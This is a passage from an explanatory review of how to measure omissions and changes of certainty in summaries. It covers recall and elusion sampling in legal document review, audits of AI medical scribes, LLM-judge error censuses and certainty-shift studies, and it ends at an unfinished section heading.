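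Intuition is a poor guide to how much a search has missed. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, describe a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron in which experienced legal staff searched a large collection by keyword. The staff believed they were finding at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they found only about 20%.

Document reviewers use three measures:

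Recall = (relevant documents found) ÷ (all relevant documents)

Precision = (relevant documents found) ÷ (all documents selected)

Elusion = (relevant documents in the discarded pile) ÷ (all documents in the discarded pile)

In document review, recall is the share of relevant documents that the search finds, and it corresponds to a summary's coverage. It is difficult to measure directly because nobody knows how many relevant documents exist. Elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, is easier to measure because a reviewer can read a random sample of the discarded documents.

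Suppose a review finds 1,700 relevant documents and discards 8,000 others. A lawyer reads 400 of the discarded documents, chosen at random, and finds that 8 are relevant.

Elusion = 8 ÷ 400 = 2%

Missed documents = 2% × 8,000 = 160

Recall = 1,700 ÷ (1,700 + 160) = 91%

A different random sample might have contained 5 relevant documents or 12. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a small percentage, gives a 95% confidence interval for elusion of about 1.0% to 3.9%. That means between 81 and 312 missed documents, and recall between 85% and 95%. The company could reasonably report recall of "about 91%" but couldn't claim to have shown that recall was above 90%. The interval assumes that the lawyer judged all 400 documents correctly.

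If the lawyer had found no relevant documents in the sample, the company still couldn't rule out having missed some. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the sample size to get an upper limit, with 95% confidence, on the share of discarded documents that are relevant. For a sample of 400, the limit is 0.75%, or 60 of the 8,000 discarded documents.

Low elusion doesn't guarantee high recall. In the example, 2% of the discarded documents were relevant, but the review missed 9% of all the relevant documents. The difference can be much larger. Ahmadia and colleagues imagine a collection of a million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. A review discards 900,000, and 5% of those are relevant, so it misses 45,000 relevant documents and recall is 55%.

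Recall estimates are least certain when relevant documents are rare. In another of their examples, about 2% of 500,000 documents are relevant, and a sample of 1,500 discarded documents contains 10 relevant ones. The estimated recall is 67%, with a confidence interval of 41% to 83%.

Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that whoever reads the sample shouldn't know how the review classified each document. The reader can look at the disagreements afterwards and correct any mistakes, but should log every change. They reject the idea that a review is complete once recall reaches a fixed level such as 75% or 80%, because American court rules require a reasonable search in proportion to the case. The content of the missed documents also matters, since missing 160 near-copies of emails already found does less harm than missing a single unknown contract.

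An auditor could apply the same idea to a deposition summary that cites page numbers. If the summary cites 60 pages of a 300-page transcript, the other 240 are the discarded pile. Reading 40 of them at random would give a rough estimate of how many contain material testimony. But if those 240 pages contain one damaging admission, the sample has only a 17% chance of including it. Sampling is therefore better for assessing a summariser across many depositions than for clearing one summary before a trial. It would also miss facts that the summary left out from the pages it cites, such as the anchorages.

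### A test of AI document review

Lawyers have begun to use language models to decide which documents are relevant. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues (2026) tested Relativity's aiR for Review, which then ran on a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used 1,600 documents, mostly emails and attachments, from a company's response to a regulator's subpoena. Two lawyers who had led the original review split the documents between them and judged each one afresh, finding 559 relevant.

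The tool marked 554 documents as relevant, and the lawyers agreed on 469 of them. Recall was 83.9% (469/559) and precision was 84.7% (469/554). These published figures replace the 89% and 85% given in a draft of the article.

The results depend on how the lawyers treat the documents the tool rated "borderline". There were 368 of these, and 69 were relevant. If the lawyers count them all as selected, recall rises to 96.2% but precision falls to 58.4%.

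The borderline group also shows why the discarded pile has to include everything the review didn't select. Of the 90 relevant documents the tool missed, 69 were borderline, 10 were among the 600 it marked as not relevant, 9 were among those it failed to process, and 2 were among those it marked as junk. An elusion test of the "not relevant" group alone would have given a rate of 1.7% (10 of 600) and overlooked the other 80 documents.

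The tool worked only from text extracted from the files. It couldn't detect ticked boxes on forms, and it did badly on an issue that depended on a document's date. A fact list drawn from the same text would have the same gaps, so an auditor should compare the extracted text with the original document.

The study covers one closed case, and each document had only one final judge. It also tests the selection of documents, not summaries of them. A tool could select the engineer's deposition as relevant and then omit the anchorages from its summary, and the omission would not lower its recall in a study like this.

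### Evidence on summaries in use

Very little published evidence exists on the AI deposition summaries that lawyers already use. No public audit appears to have compared a commercial product's summaries with a set of transcripts and reported how much material testimony they omitted. Gavel is the closest published test, but it covers whole case files and general-purpose models. A vendor's own accuracy figure is no substitute for a public audit unless the vendor also publishes the transcripts, the fact lists and the scoring rule.

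Lawyers therefore have to do much of the testing themselves. The National Law Review reports that, under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts may not need to check every summary after testing the tool on a smaller set and finding the summaries accurate. The article calls this guidance incomplete.

If a lawyer checks only 30 randomly chosen summaries and finds no faults, up to 10% of the rest could still have faults, by the rule of three. The lawyer also has to start from the contracts, because an accurate summary can still leave out every termination clause.

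## How clinical audits count omissions, and why their rates differ

An AI scribe records a medical consultation, converts the speech to text and uses a language model to draft the clinical note. The clinician then checks, corrects and signs the draft. An auditor treats the recording or its transcript as the source and the note as the summary.

To catch an omission, the clinician has to remember what the patient said. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, note that this is even harder when clinicians review their notes after seeing several patients. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, obtained editing data for 960 AI drafts from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, and found that physicians had left 143 of them (15%) unchanged.

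Auditors either rate the whole note on a scale or count its individual errors.

### Rating a whole note

The usual scale is the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, or PDQI-9, which dates from 2012 and was meant for notes written by human physicians. Raters score a note from 1 to 5 on each of nine qualities, such as accuracy, organisation and brevity, so the total ranges from 9 to 45. Only thoroughness is directly about omissions. According to *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a thorough note is complete and documents all the issues important to the patient. A note that gets the lowest mark for thoroughness and full marks for everything else still scores 41 out of 45.

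Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument*, adapted the scale for AI summaries of a patient's earlier notes. Some of the developers work for Epic Systems, which sells health-record software. Their version, PDSQI-9, has a more precise rule for thoroughness. An omission is pertinent if the missing detail could directly affect a decision about the patient's care, and potentially pertinent if the detail is only useful to know. For example, if a specialist recommends that the family doctor arrange a bone scan, leaving that out of a summary for the family doctor is a pertinent omission. If the specialist has already ordered the scan, the omission is only potentially pertinent.

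| Score for thoroughness | Omissions in the summary |
|---|---|
| 5 | None |
| 4 | Some potentially pertinent |
| 3 | One pertinent |
| 2 | One pertinent and several potentially pertinent |
| 1 | More than one pertinent |

A pertinent omission is close to what accountants call a material one. The scale can't distinguish two pertinent omissions from ten, a weakness it shares with the journalists' ratings of whole answers. The scale also has no score for a summary with one pertinent and one potentially pertinent omission.

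Two comparisons of AI and human notes show that a thoroughness score gives little information about what a note omits. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study by Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration, the US health service for military veterans. They gave recordings of five standardised primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters scored the notes on a modified PDQI-9 without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher in every case, and the AI notes scored especially low on thoroughness.

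Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, found the opposite for thoroughness. The scribe company Suki ran the study, testing its own product on 97 recorded visits. Raters scored the AI notes 4.22 out of 5 for thoroughness on average, and the physicians' notes 3.80. However, a single physician wrote all the comparison notes in each specialty, so one terse writer could lower the human score for a whole field. Neither set of scores shows which facts were missing, so a reader can't tell whether the raters disagreed about omissions or had different notes in front of them.

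### How well raters agree

Croxford and colleagues had seven physicians make 779 evaluations with PDSQI-9. For thoroughness, they report an intraclass correlation of 0.793, on a scale where 1 is perfect reliability. That figure describes the average score of five raters. A standard formula converts it to the reliability of one rater:

Reliability of one rater = R ÷ (k − (k − 1) × R)

Here R is the reliability of the average and k is the number of raters. With R = 0.793 and k = 5, the formula gives 0.43. This is close to the 0.42 that Croxford and colleagues obtained for thoroughness using Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between individual raters, corrected for chance. The reliability of an audit with one rater per note is therefore likely to be about 0.4, not 0.8.

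The evidence for the older PDQI-9 is mixed. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 study by Walker and colleagues, who had 220 emergency department notes rated twice. The two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.07.

Palm and colleagues report high agreement between raters in most specialties, but their measure, rWG, can be high even when raters don't distinguish good notes from bad ones. It compares the spread of the raters' scores with the spread that random scoring would produce, so two raters who gave every note a 4 would have perfect agreement. One of the two cardiology raters also gave consistently lower scores than the others.

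Suki's researchers have since criticized the scale in a white paper, described in Fierce Healthcare's *As AI scribe adoption grows*. They compared 84 pairs of notes and found that reviewers disagreed even about what counted as a hallucination. They concluded that PDQI-9 is poorly suited to finding missing diagnoses and invented doses. Suki is exploring its own rubric, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the low correlation in Walker's study supports it.

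### Counting errors

In an error count, a checker records each error and classifies it. Biro and colleagues turned recordings of 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. Medical residents played the physician and researchers played the patient while one of two commercial scribes listened. The residents then looked for errors in the 44 draft notes, and two reviewers classified each error as an omission, an addition, a wrong output, or irrelevant or misplaced text.

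They found 127 errors in 31 of the notes. Omissions made up 83% of the first product's errors (55 of 66) and 54% of the second's (33 of 61). Part of that gap comes from irrelevant or misplaced text, which accounted for 15 of the second product's errors and 4 of the first's. Without those 15, omissions would have made up 72% of the second product's errors.

*Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024) tested a general-purpose chatbot instead of a commercial scribe. ChatGPT-4 wrote three notes for each of 14 simulated visits. On average, 86.3% of the errors were omissions, 10.5% were additions and 3.2% were incorrect facts.

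Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played 14 recorded simulations to four commercial scribes and a free one. As in the fact-list audits of legal summaries, they compared each note with a list of key elements, here clinical ones chosen by two experts for each case. On average, the scribes omitted or misreported 26.3% of the elements, and omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. Because the check started from the source, it was better suited to finding omissions than invented details, which may have raised the share of omissions.

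Anderson and colleagues also rated the same notes on PDQI-9, which makes it possible to compare the two instruments.

| Scribe | Key elements omitted | PDQI-9 score (9 to 45) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 13.3% | 35.0 |
| B | 17.9% | 38.4 |
| C | 17.3% | 39.4 |
| D | 18.7% | 35.5 |
| E (free) | 34.1% | 32.3 |

Scribe A omitted the least, but three of the other four scored higher on the PDQI-9, so a clinic choosing by that score would have passed it over. Scribe E omitted more than two and a half times as much as Scribe A but scored only 2.7 points lower. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025) found something similar with a three-point scale in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*. They rated the notes of all six scribes they tested as good to excellent, although omissions were among the common errors.

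Anderson and colleagues had two clinicians grade the potential harm of each error. Nine of the 13 most dangerous errors involved omissions. The only error they graded as potentially fatal also softened the treatment plan. The clinician in the simulation had ordered immediate admission and a specific antibiotic for a patient with sepsis. Scribe E's note described admission as something to consider and made antibiotics conditional on a confirmed infection, without naming the drug or dose.

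Taylor and colleagues studied real visits in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians used a scribe to draft 7,545 notes and judged 356 of their own. They found an omission in 64 of those 356 notes (18%) and an invented statement in 41 (11.5%). Seven notes (2%) had an omission that the physician considered a serious or imminent risk if nobody corrected it.

That study counted an omission when the note lacked anything the physician would have included when writing it without AI. This standard depends on the physician's habits, as does the similar one Lin and colleagues use for medical records. Physicians applied it from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and may well have forgotten some of the same details that the scribe left out. They had also volunteered for the pilot, and most judged fewer notes than the organisers had requested. The true rate is therefore uncertain,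 and 18% may be too low.

The lowest figures come from a vendor-affiliated study by Asgari and colleagues (2025), which Fox and colleagues describe as the largest sentence-level annotation of notes written by language models. Fifty doctors checked 12,999 note sentences. They classified 1.47% of these as hallucinations and 3.45% of the transcript sentences as omitted.

### Three percentages for the same notes

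The figures of 86%, 18% and 3.45% are shares of different things, so they don't show that one scribe omits 25 times as much as another. Suppose two scribes each write notes for the same ten consultations, and each transcript has 100 sentences. Both scribes omit three important sentences from each of two consultations and nothing important from the other eight. They differ only in how much they invent.

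| | Scribe X | Scribe Y |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 6 | 6 |
| Inventions | 2 | 10 |
| Omissions as a share of errors | 6/8 = 75% | 6/16 = 38% |
| Share of notes with an omission | 2/10 = 20% | 2/10 = 20% |
| Share of transcript sentences omitted | 6/1,000 = 0.6% | 6/1,000 = 0.6% |

Omissions make up a smaller share of Scribe Y's errors only because its notes contain more invented statements. The share of notes with an omission depends on how the omissions are spread. If the same six omissions had fallen in six different notes, that share would have been 60%. The share of sentences is tiny because the denominator includes everything said in the consultation, and most of that, such as greetings and repeated questions, doesn't belong in the note.

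Taylor and colleagues' data show the same effect. Physicians recorded 142 faults in the 356 notes, counting each type at most once per note. Omissions accounted for 64 of these faults, so they appeared in 18% of notes but made up 45% of recorded faults.

The problem also affects rates of invented statements. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, lists published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lower end matches Asgari's figure, which is a share of sentences. The share of notes affected would be higher for the same set of notes, because a note counts if even one of its sentences is invented.

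### A census of three scribes

Audits can differ even when they use the same denominator, because checkers have to decide what counts as an error. The best evidence on this comes from a large audit of three commercial scribes that Fox and colleagues published in August 2026. They work for Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in how people judge scribes. They say they used none of the company's products to produce the results.

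Fox and colleagues used 142 consultations. Fifty-seven were recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. None involved real patients, and the scribes had no access to a medical record. Two scribes listened to audio, while the third received transcripts and wrote two versions of most notes. The scribes produced 565 notes, most in August 2026 and the rest in June.

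AI models did almost all the checking:

1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times. In 11 of the searches it looked for one kind of error, such as an omission or a wrong dose, and in the last it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors.
2. The same model rated the importance of each one, and 5,898 passed this filter.
3. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 separately reviewed each remaining candidate against the full note and transcript. Their instruction was to reject it if the note was at all defensible. When they disagreed, a third model, GPT-5.4, decided.

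The reviewers accepted 618 candidates, or about 10%. These affected 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval: 27.0% to 35.6%). Wrong output made up 33.5% of the accepted findings, additions 29.3%, omissions 23.1% and misplaced text 7.4%. The researchers' sorting program couldn't classify the rest.

The 618 findings include duplicates, because several searches could find the same error. Fox and colleagues estimate about 265 distinct errors, though another way of grouping the findings gives between 352 and 529. Counting affected notes avoids this double counting.

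The largest group of findings, 111, concerned allergies and medication. In one consultation, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. The patient had chest pain, so a doctor who trusted the note might have withheld a drug the patient needed. In another 53 findings, the note left out a diagnosis that the clinician had stated. All 53 came from one scribe, which suggests a fault in how that product structures its notes. In 42 findings, the note described a physical examination although the consultation was remote.

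Some notes changed the certainty or severity of what the clinician said. One recorded a heart test as done when the clinician had only planned it. Another listed two antibiotics as prescribed when the clinician had offered a choice between them. A third gave sudden weight gain as a reason to book a routine appointment, when the clinician had told the patient to make urgent contact if it happened.

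Working without medical records raised the scribes' error rate. They invented names or sexes for patients when the recording didn't supply them, and they turned words such as "yesterday" into calendar dates. Without these two groups of findings, the share of affected notes falls from 31.3% to 24.8%. The share for a scribe connected to a patient's record could be higher or lower than 24.8%, since the record might prevent other errors or introduce new ones.

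The rates for the individual scribes were 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%, but Fox and colleagues warn against ranking them. The scribe with the lowest rate was the only one given transcripts, so it couldn't make speech-recognition errors. The order of the other two reverses when the invented identities and dates are excluded.

### How the instruction changed the count

Fox and colleagues then tested how much the results depended on the review instruction. They had Claude Opus 5 review all 1,295 candidate errors in a sample of 115 notes again, with the same model, notes, transcripts and settings but a new instruction. The model was now to accept a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected before it entered the record, even if the error was minor or arguable.

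Claude Opus 5 accepted 79.0% of candidates, up from 9.3%. The researchers had also kept each model's original verdicts, so they could compare four ways of reviewing the same candidates.

| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates accepted | Notes with an accepted error | Omissions as a share of accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
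| Both models with a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

An honest auditor could therefore report that either 28% or 97% of these notes contained an error. The rate also depends on the model. GPT-5.5 flagged about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 under the same strict instruction. Adding a second model and a tiebreak made little difference to the total.

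The lenient reviewer accepted every candidate that the strict procedure had accepted, plus 889 more. The two instructions therefore set different thresholds for what counts as an error, and neither result is the true error rate. A hospital looking for indisputable errors might prefer the strict count, while the lenient count would be more useful for estimating how much editing clinicians would have to do.

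According to Fox and colleagues, two vendor-run studies also found that rates depended on how the notes were assessed. Vachhani and colleagues (2026) reduced the share of content flagged in a set of notes from 35.2% to 9.1% by treating reasonable clinical inferences as supported. Bergman and colleagues (2026) reported errors in 24.4% of AI notes when an automated reviewer checked them and in 6.2% when clinicians checked them unaided.

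A strict instruction to reject anything defensible doesn't reduce all kinds of error equally. In the full census, the reviewers accepted 32.2% of the candidates about wrong doses or measurements and 24.6% of those about invented content. They accepted only 6.1% of the candidates from the search for omissions, and 4.5% of those about plans or possibilities that a note presented as done or definite. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but it takes judgement to decide whether a fact belonged in the note or whether the note was too certain, and the note can usually be defended on such points. Auditors looking for omissions or certainty inflation should therefore be wary of this instruction.

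### Why omissions were only 23% of the findings

The census's omission share of 23.1% is far below the 54% to 86% in the audits by Biro, Anderson, Kernberg and their colleagues. Fox and colleagues argue that differences in method can produce such gaps. Their experiment only partly supports this. The omission share varied by about 12 points across the four ways of reviewing, from 22.3% to 33.9%. Omissions made up 31.1% of the candidates in the sample, so even if a reviewer had accepted every candidate, the share would have been well below 54%.

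Most of the gap must therefore come from something other than the review instruction. The search is one likely cause, because only one of the 11 targeted searches was for omissions in general, whereas people who compare a note with a list of key facts look mainly for missing ones. Duplicate findings may also have changed the proportions. The 42 findings about invented examinations came from about 13 distinct errors, while the 53 about missing diagnoses came from about 32. The scribes may differ as well, since Biro and colleagues used the same method on two products and found a 29-point gap between them.

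Omission rates also depend on whether a fact counts as present anywhere in the note or only in the section where readers would look for it. A second AI check of 40 candidate omissions that reviewers had rejected found that they rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. A clinician who looks for a drug in the medication list may miss it if it appears only in a paragraph about the patient's history. Some auditors would call that an omission and others would call it misplaced text, so an audit should state which rule it uses.

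When Fox and colleagues counted notes instead of errors, 15.4% contained at least one omission. This is close to the 18% that Taylor and colleagues found with the same denominator. But one result came from AI models under a strict instruction and the other from physicians who relied on their memories, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

### What the clinicians' checks established

Two doctors checked samples of the census results without knowing which candidates the AI reviewers had accepted. Fox, the lead author, upheld 20 of 21 accepted findings. Hannah Warren-Miell, who had no other role in the study, upheld all 12 in a separate sample. This is good evidence that most of the 618 findings describe real faults, but the samples are small. The confidence intervals are 77% to 99% for Fox's result and 76% to 100% for Warren-Miell's.

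The samples also included 13 candidates that the AI reviewers had rated as important but rejected, and the doctors judged all 13 to be genuine errors. On this evidence, the strict instruction removed genuine errors, and 31.3% probably underestimates the share of notes that a clinician would want to correct. The search may also have missed other errors, and nobody checked the 7,780 candidates that the first importance filter removed.

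Between them, the two doctors accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw. They may have been right each time, or they may have tended to agree with any error pointed out to them. The samples contained no deliberately false flags, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations. The doctors also saw different items, so the results don't show how far they agree with each other. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

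Fox and colleagues have published their instructions, the AI reviewers' verdicts and the transcript evidence for all 618 findings. This makes Composo's commercial interest less of a concern, because others can repeat the method on any scribe they have access to. But they can't fully recheck the original results, because the company has withheld the notes and the product names. A companion paper by the same researchers examines whether AI judges notice omissions deliberately planted in a note.

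NHS England requires organisations that adopt an AI scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, according to Fox and colleagues, but it doesn't set a standard for measuring that rate, so a buyer should also ask for the review instruction and the denominator. The 115 notes in the experiment gave a confidence interval of 20.5% to 36.6% for the share with an error under the strict procedure, so an audit of that size couldn't reliably distinguish two scribes whose true rates were ten points apart.

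## How to measure a change of tone or certainty

A checker using a fact list may mark a claim as present in a summary without noticing that the claim has become milder or firmer. Researchers have measured such changes in four ways: labeling the tone of both texts, looking for framing in the summary, comparing the certainty of matching claims, and changing one detail of the source to see whether the summary changes too.

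### Labelling the tone of both texts

The simplest method is to give the source and the summary one tone label each and count how often the labels differ. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues applied it to 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Four models wrote summaries, and GPT-4o-mini labelled every source and summary as positive, neutral or negative.

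For the reviews, the label changed in 14.5% to 16% of cases with three of the models and in 34.5% with the fourth, Phi-3-mini. For the interviews, it changed in 22% to 26% of cases with all four. The models include GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3, which are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current products. The newer results below are about certainty rather than positive or negative tone.

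A table of the shifts is more useful than the total.

| Change of label | Interviews, GPT-3.5-turbo | Reviews, GPT-3.5-turbo | Reviews, Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive to neutral | 1.9% | 7.4% | 21.2% |
| Negative to neutral | 11.2% | 3.9% | 6.9% |
| Neutral to positive | 2.9% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Neutral to negative | 8.6% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Positive to negative | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Negative to positive | 0.1% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
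| Any change | 24.8% | 16.0% | 34.5% |

An audit should report positive and negative shifts separately, because they cancel out in an average. In the interviews, 14.2% of GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries were more positive than the source and 10.6% were more negative. If an auditor scored positive as 1, neutral as 0 and negative as −1, the average shift would be less than 0.04, even though about a quarter of the summaries had a different label from their source.

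One label for a whole text also can't show what caused the change. In one of the reviews, a customer called a tablet fun, useful and light but returned it because it had too little storage. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. The summary kept the complaints and dropped several compliments, without making any complaint much harsher.

Three labels are also too coarse to detect most softening. If a summary of the engineer's note changed "severe corrosion" to "some corrosion", both texts might well be labeled negative, and the table would show no change.

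### Looking for framing in the summary

Framing means selecting and emphasising facts in a way that favours one interpretation. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) measured how often framing appears in one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. In one of their examples, the human-written summary reports the sale of donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages in South Africa, while a model's summary of the same article describes "a growing scandal".

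They collected 15,499 summaries from 27 systems. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each one was framed, and an expert labelled a random sample of 320, settling doubtful cases with a second expert. Agreement between the models' votes and the expert labels was 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Because the experts settled the doubtful cases together, this figure doesn't show how far two experts working separately would agree.

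Pastorino and Moosavi used the expert labels to correct the models' counts. The experts found framing in 77.8% of the summaries that the models had marked as framed, and in 16.3% of those marked as not framed. If the models mark 20 of a system's 100 summaries as framed, the corrected rate is therefore:

(20 × 0.778 + 80 × 0.163) ÷ 100 = 29%

An auditor could use the same correction with any AI judge, but it has two limits. The corrected rate cannot fall below 16.3% or rise above 77.8%, so it understates large differences between systems. The correction also assumes that the judges make the same mistakes on every system, and 320 labels across 27 systems, about 12 each, are too few to check that.

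Larger models, such as GPT-4 and early versions of Claude and Llama, often framed more than the human writers. The human rate was about 53% for political news and 31% for health and science, and many of the larger models exceeded both rates. These models are also old.

The main weakness is that the judges label the summary without comparing it with the article. If the article presents the sale of donkey meat as a scandal, a summary that does the same may be faithful. The yes-or-no label also doesn't record which way a summary leans, so one that excuses a company counts the same as one that condemns it.

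### Comparing certainty claim by claim

A checker can avoid both problems by pairing each claim in the source with its counterpart in the summary and judging which is more certain. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, did this mainly with single sentences, where a model has less room to omit or invent content. They used 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, including 400 they selected for wording such as "suggests".

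Five models paraphrased the sentences. They also rewrote the scientific findings as news for *The New York Times* and the X-ray findings in plain language for patients. GPT-5.4-mini then compared each original with its rewrite on a five-point scale. The texts were labeled only A and B, and the researchers ran each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. If the two verdicts were opposite, the researchers counted the pair as a tie.

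The table shows the share of rewrites that were more or less certain than the original.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
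| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Larger models didn't reliably do better. In news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of sentences, fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5. But GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%, slightly more than GPT-5.4 nano. News texts that people wrote about the same findings differed from the original in certainty in 23.9% of cases. This comparison is rough, because those writers may have had other information and different aims.

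Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output repeatedly. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. With X-ray sentences, certainty kept increasing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of these sentences more certain than the original after one rewrite and 40% after five. Anyone who summarises summaries should compare the final version with the original source, because each step may look acceptable beside the one before.

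People often disagree about which of two sentences is more certain. When 129 people rated a sample of 240 pairs, their agreement was only about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha. GPT-5.4-mini's judgments correlated at 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for the average individual rater. This supports using the model to estimate a rate across many pairs, but its judgment of any single pair is weak evidence.

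With whole documents, the checker first has to find each claim's counterpart. Belem and colleagues tried this on 500 academic abstracts and 800 X-ray reports, with tasks that included summarising. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the matched claims from abstracts and in 2% to 5% of the matched sentences from X-ray reports. These rates are provisional because the researchers haven't yet fully validated this version against human judgements.

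### A table of certainty shifts

An auditor can also rate each claim's certainty separately in the source and the summary, then tabulate the results. Suppose an auditor takes 100 claims from an engineer's reports on several bridges and looks for each one in an AI summary. In the table for this invented example, the rows show how certain the claims were in the source, and the columns show what happened to them in the summary.

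| In the source | Definite in summary | Probable in summary | Possible in summary | Missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definite | 36 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| Probable | 9 | 12 | 1 | 8 | 30 |
| Possible | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 20 |

The summary reports 76 of the claims. Of these, 53 keep their level, 18 become more certain (9 + 6 + 3) and 5 become less certain (3 + 1 + 1).

Inflation rate = 18 ÷ 76 = 24%

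Deflation rate = 5 ÷ 76 = 7%

A definite claim can't become more certain, so the auditor might prefer to divide by the 36 reported claims that were probable or possible in the source. The inflation rate is then 18/36, or 50%. The auditor should state which denominator the rate uses.

Omissions can also make a summary sound surer than its source, even if every claim it reports keeps its level of certainty. The summary omits 14 of the 50 hedged claims but only 10 of the 50 definite ones. Of the 76 claims it reports, 51 are definite, or 67%, compared with half in the source. If every reported claim had kept its level, the share would still have risen to 53% (40 of 76).

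Du and colleagues used a similar method on 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 labelled claims. They defined five levels, from a condition that is certainly absent to one a clinician has mentioned only as something to check. Three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote handover summaries for clinicians.

The summaries mentioned only 50% to 55% of the conditions. Among those they mentioned, they kept the original level of certainty for 43% to 46%, removed the wording that expressed it for 38% to 42%, and added doubt for about 2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash therefore conveyed about 23% of the source's claims with their original certainty (50% × 46%).

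The removed wording included firm denials as well as hedges. More than a third of the labelled claims were denials such as "no evidence of pneumonia", and losing the "no" would reverse the finding rather than inflate it. Du and colleagues used fixed rules to extract the claims, and their reviewers judged 82% of a sample to be correct.

Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify the level of certainty in short passages, and it was right 78.4% of the time. Failure to recognise doubt therefore probably doesn't explain most of the loss. The model did worst on "possible", which is easy to confuse with "probable". An auditor who uses a model to assign levels could merge those two and lose little, unless the difference would change a decision.

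### Why word counts mislead

Counting words such as "may" in the source and the summary would be quicker, but the result is hard to interpret, as Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) show in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*. They compared transcripts of 74 Japanese medical videos with summaries by Qwen2, a small model. Relative to length, the summaries contained far fewer conversational hedges, such as the Japanese equivalents of "kind of" and "I feel that". Formal hedges, such as "it is considered that", became slightly more common.

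Counting only formal hedges makes the summaries look more cautious than the videos, but counting all hedges makes them look less cautious. Counting words of certainty as well doesn't resolve the disagreement, because Wake and colleagues found that these were also rarer in the summaries. Some of the lost hedges may have been habits of speech that expressed little doubt.

Such changes may still affect a reader's judgement. Wake and colleagues had another model classify the videos as medically sound or misleading. It classified 1 of the 64 misleading videos as sound from the full transcripts and 32 from the summaries. They conclude that a rise in certainty alone doesn't explain these errors. The summaries contained a higher share of institutional and technical terms, which may have made bad advice look authoritative. The set included only 10 sound videos, and one researcher assigned all the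 labels.

Counting hedges also can't show which claim each hedge belongs to. Suppose a source says "The cables may be sound and the bearing is corroded", and the summary says "The cables are sound and the bearing may be corroded". Each sentence contains one "may", but the summary makes the first claim more certain and the second less certain. If a summary omits a hedged claim, the number of hedges falls even though no reported claim has become more certain.

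### When a finding becomes broader

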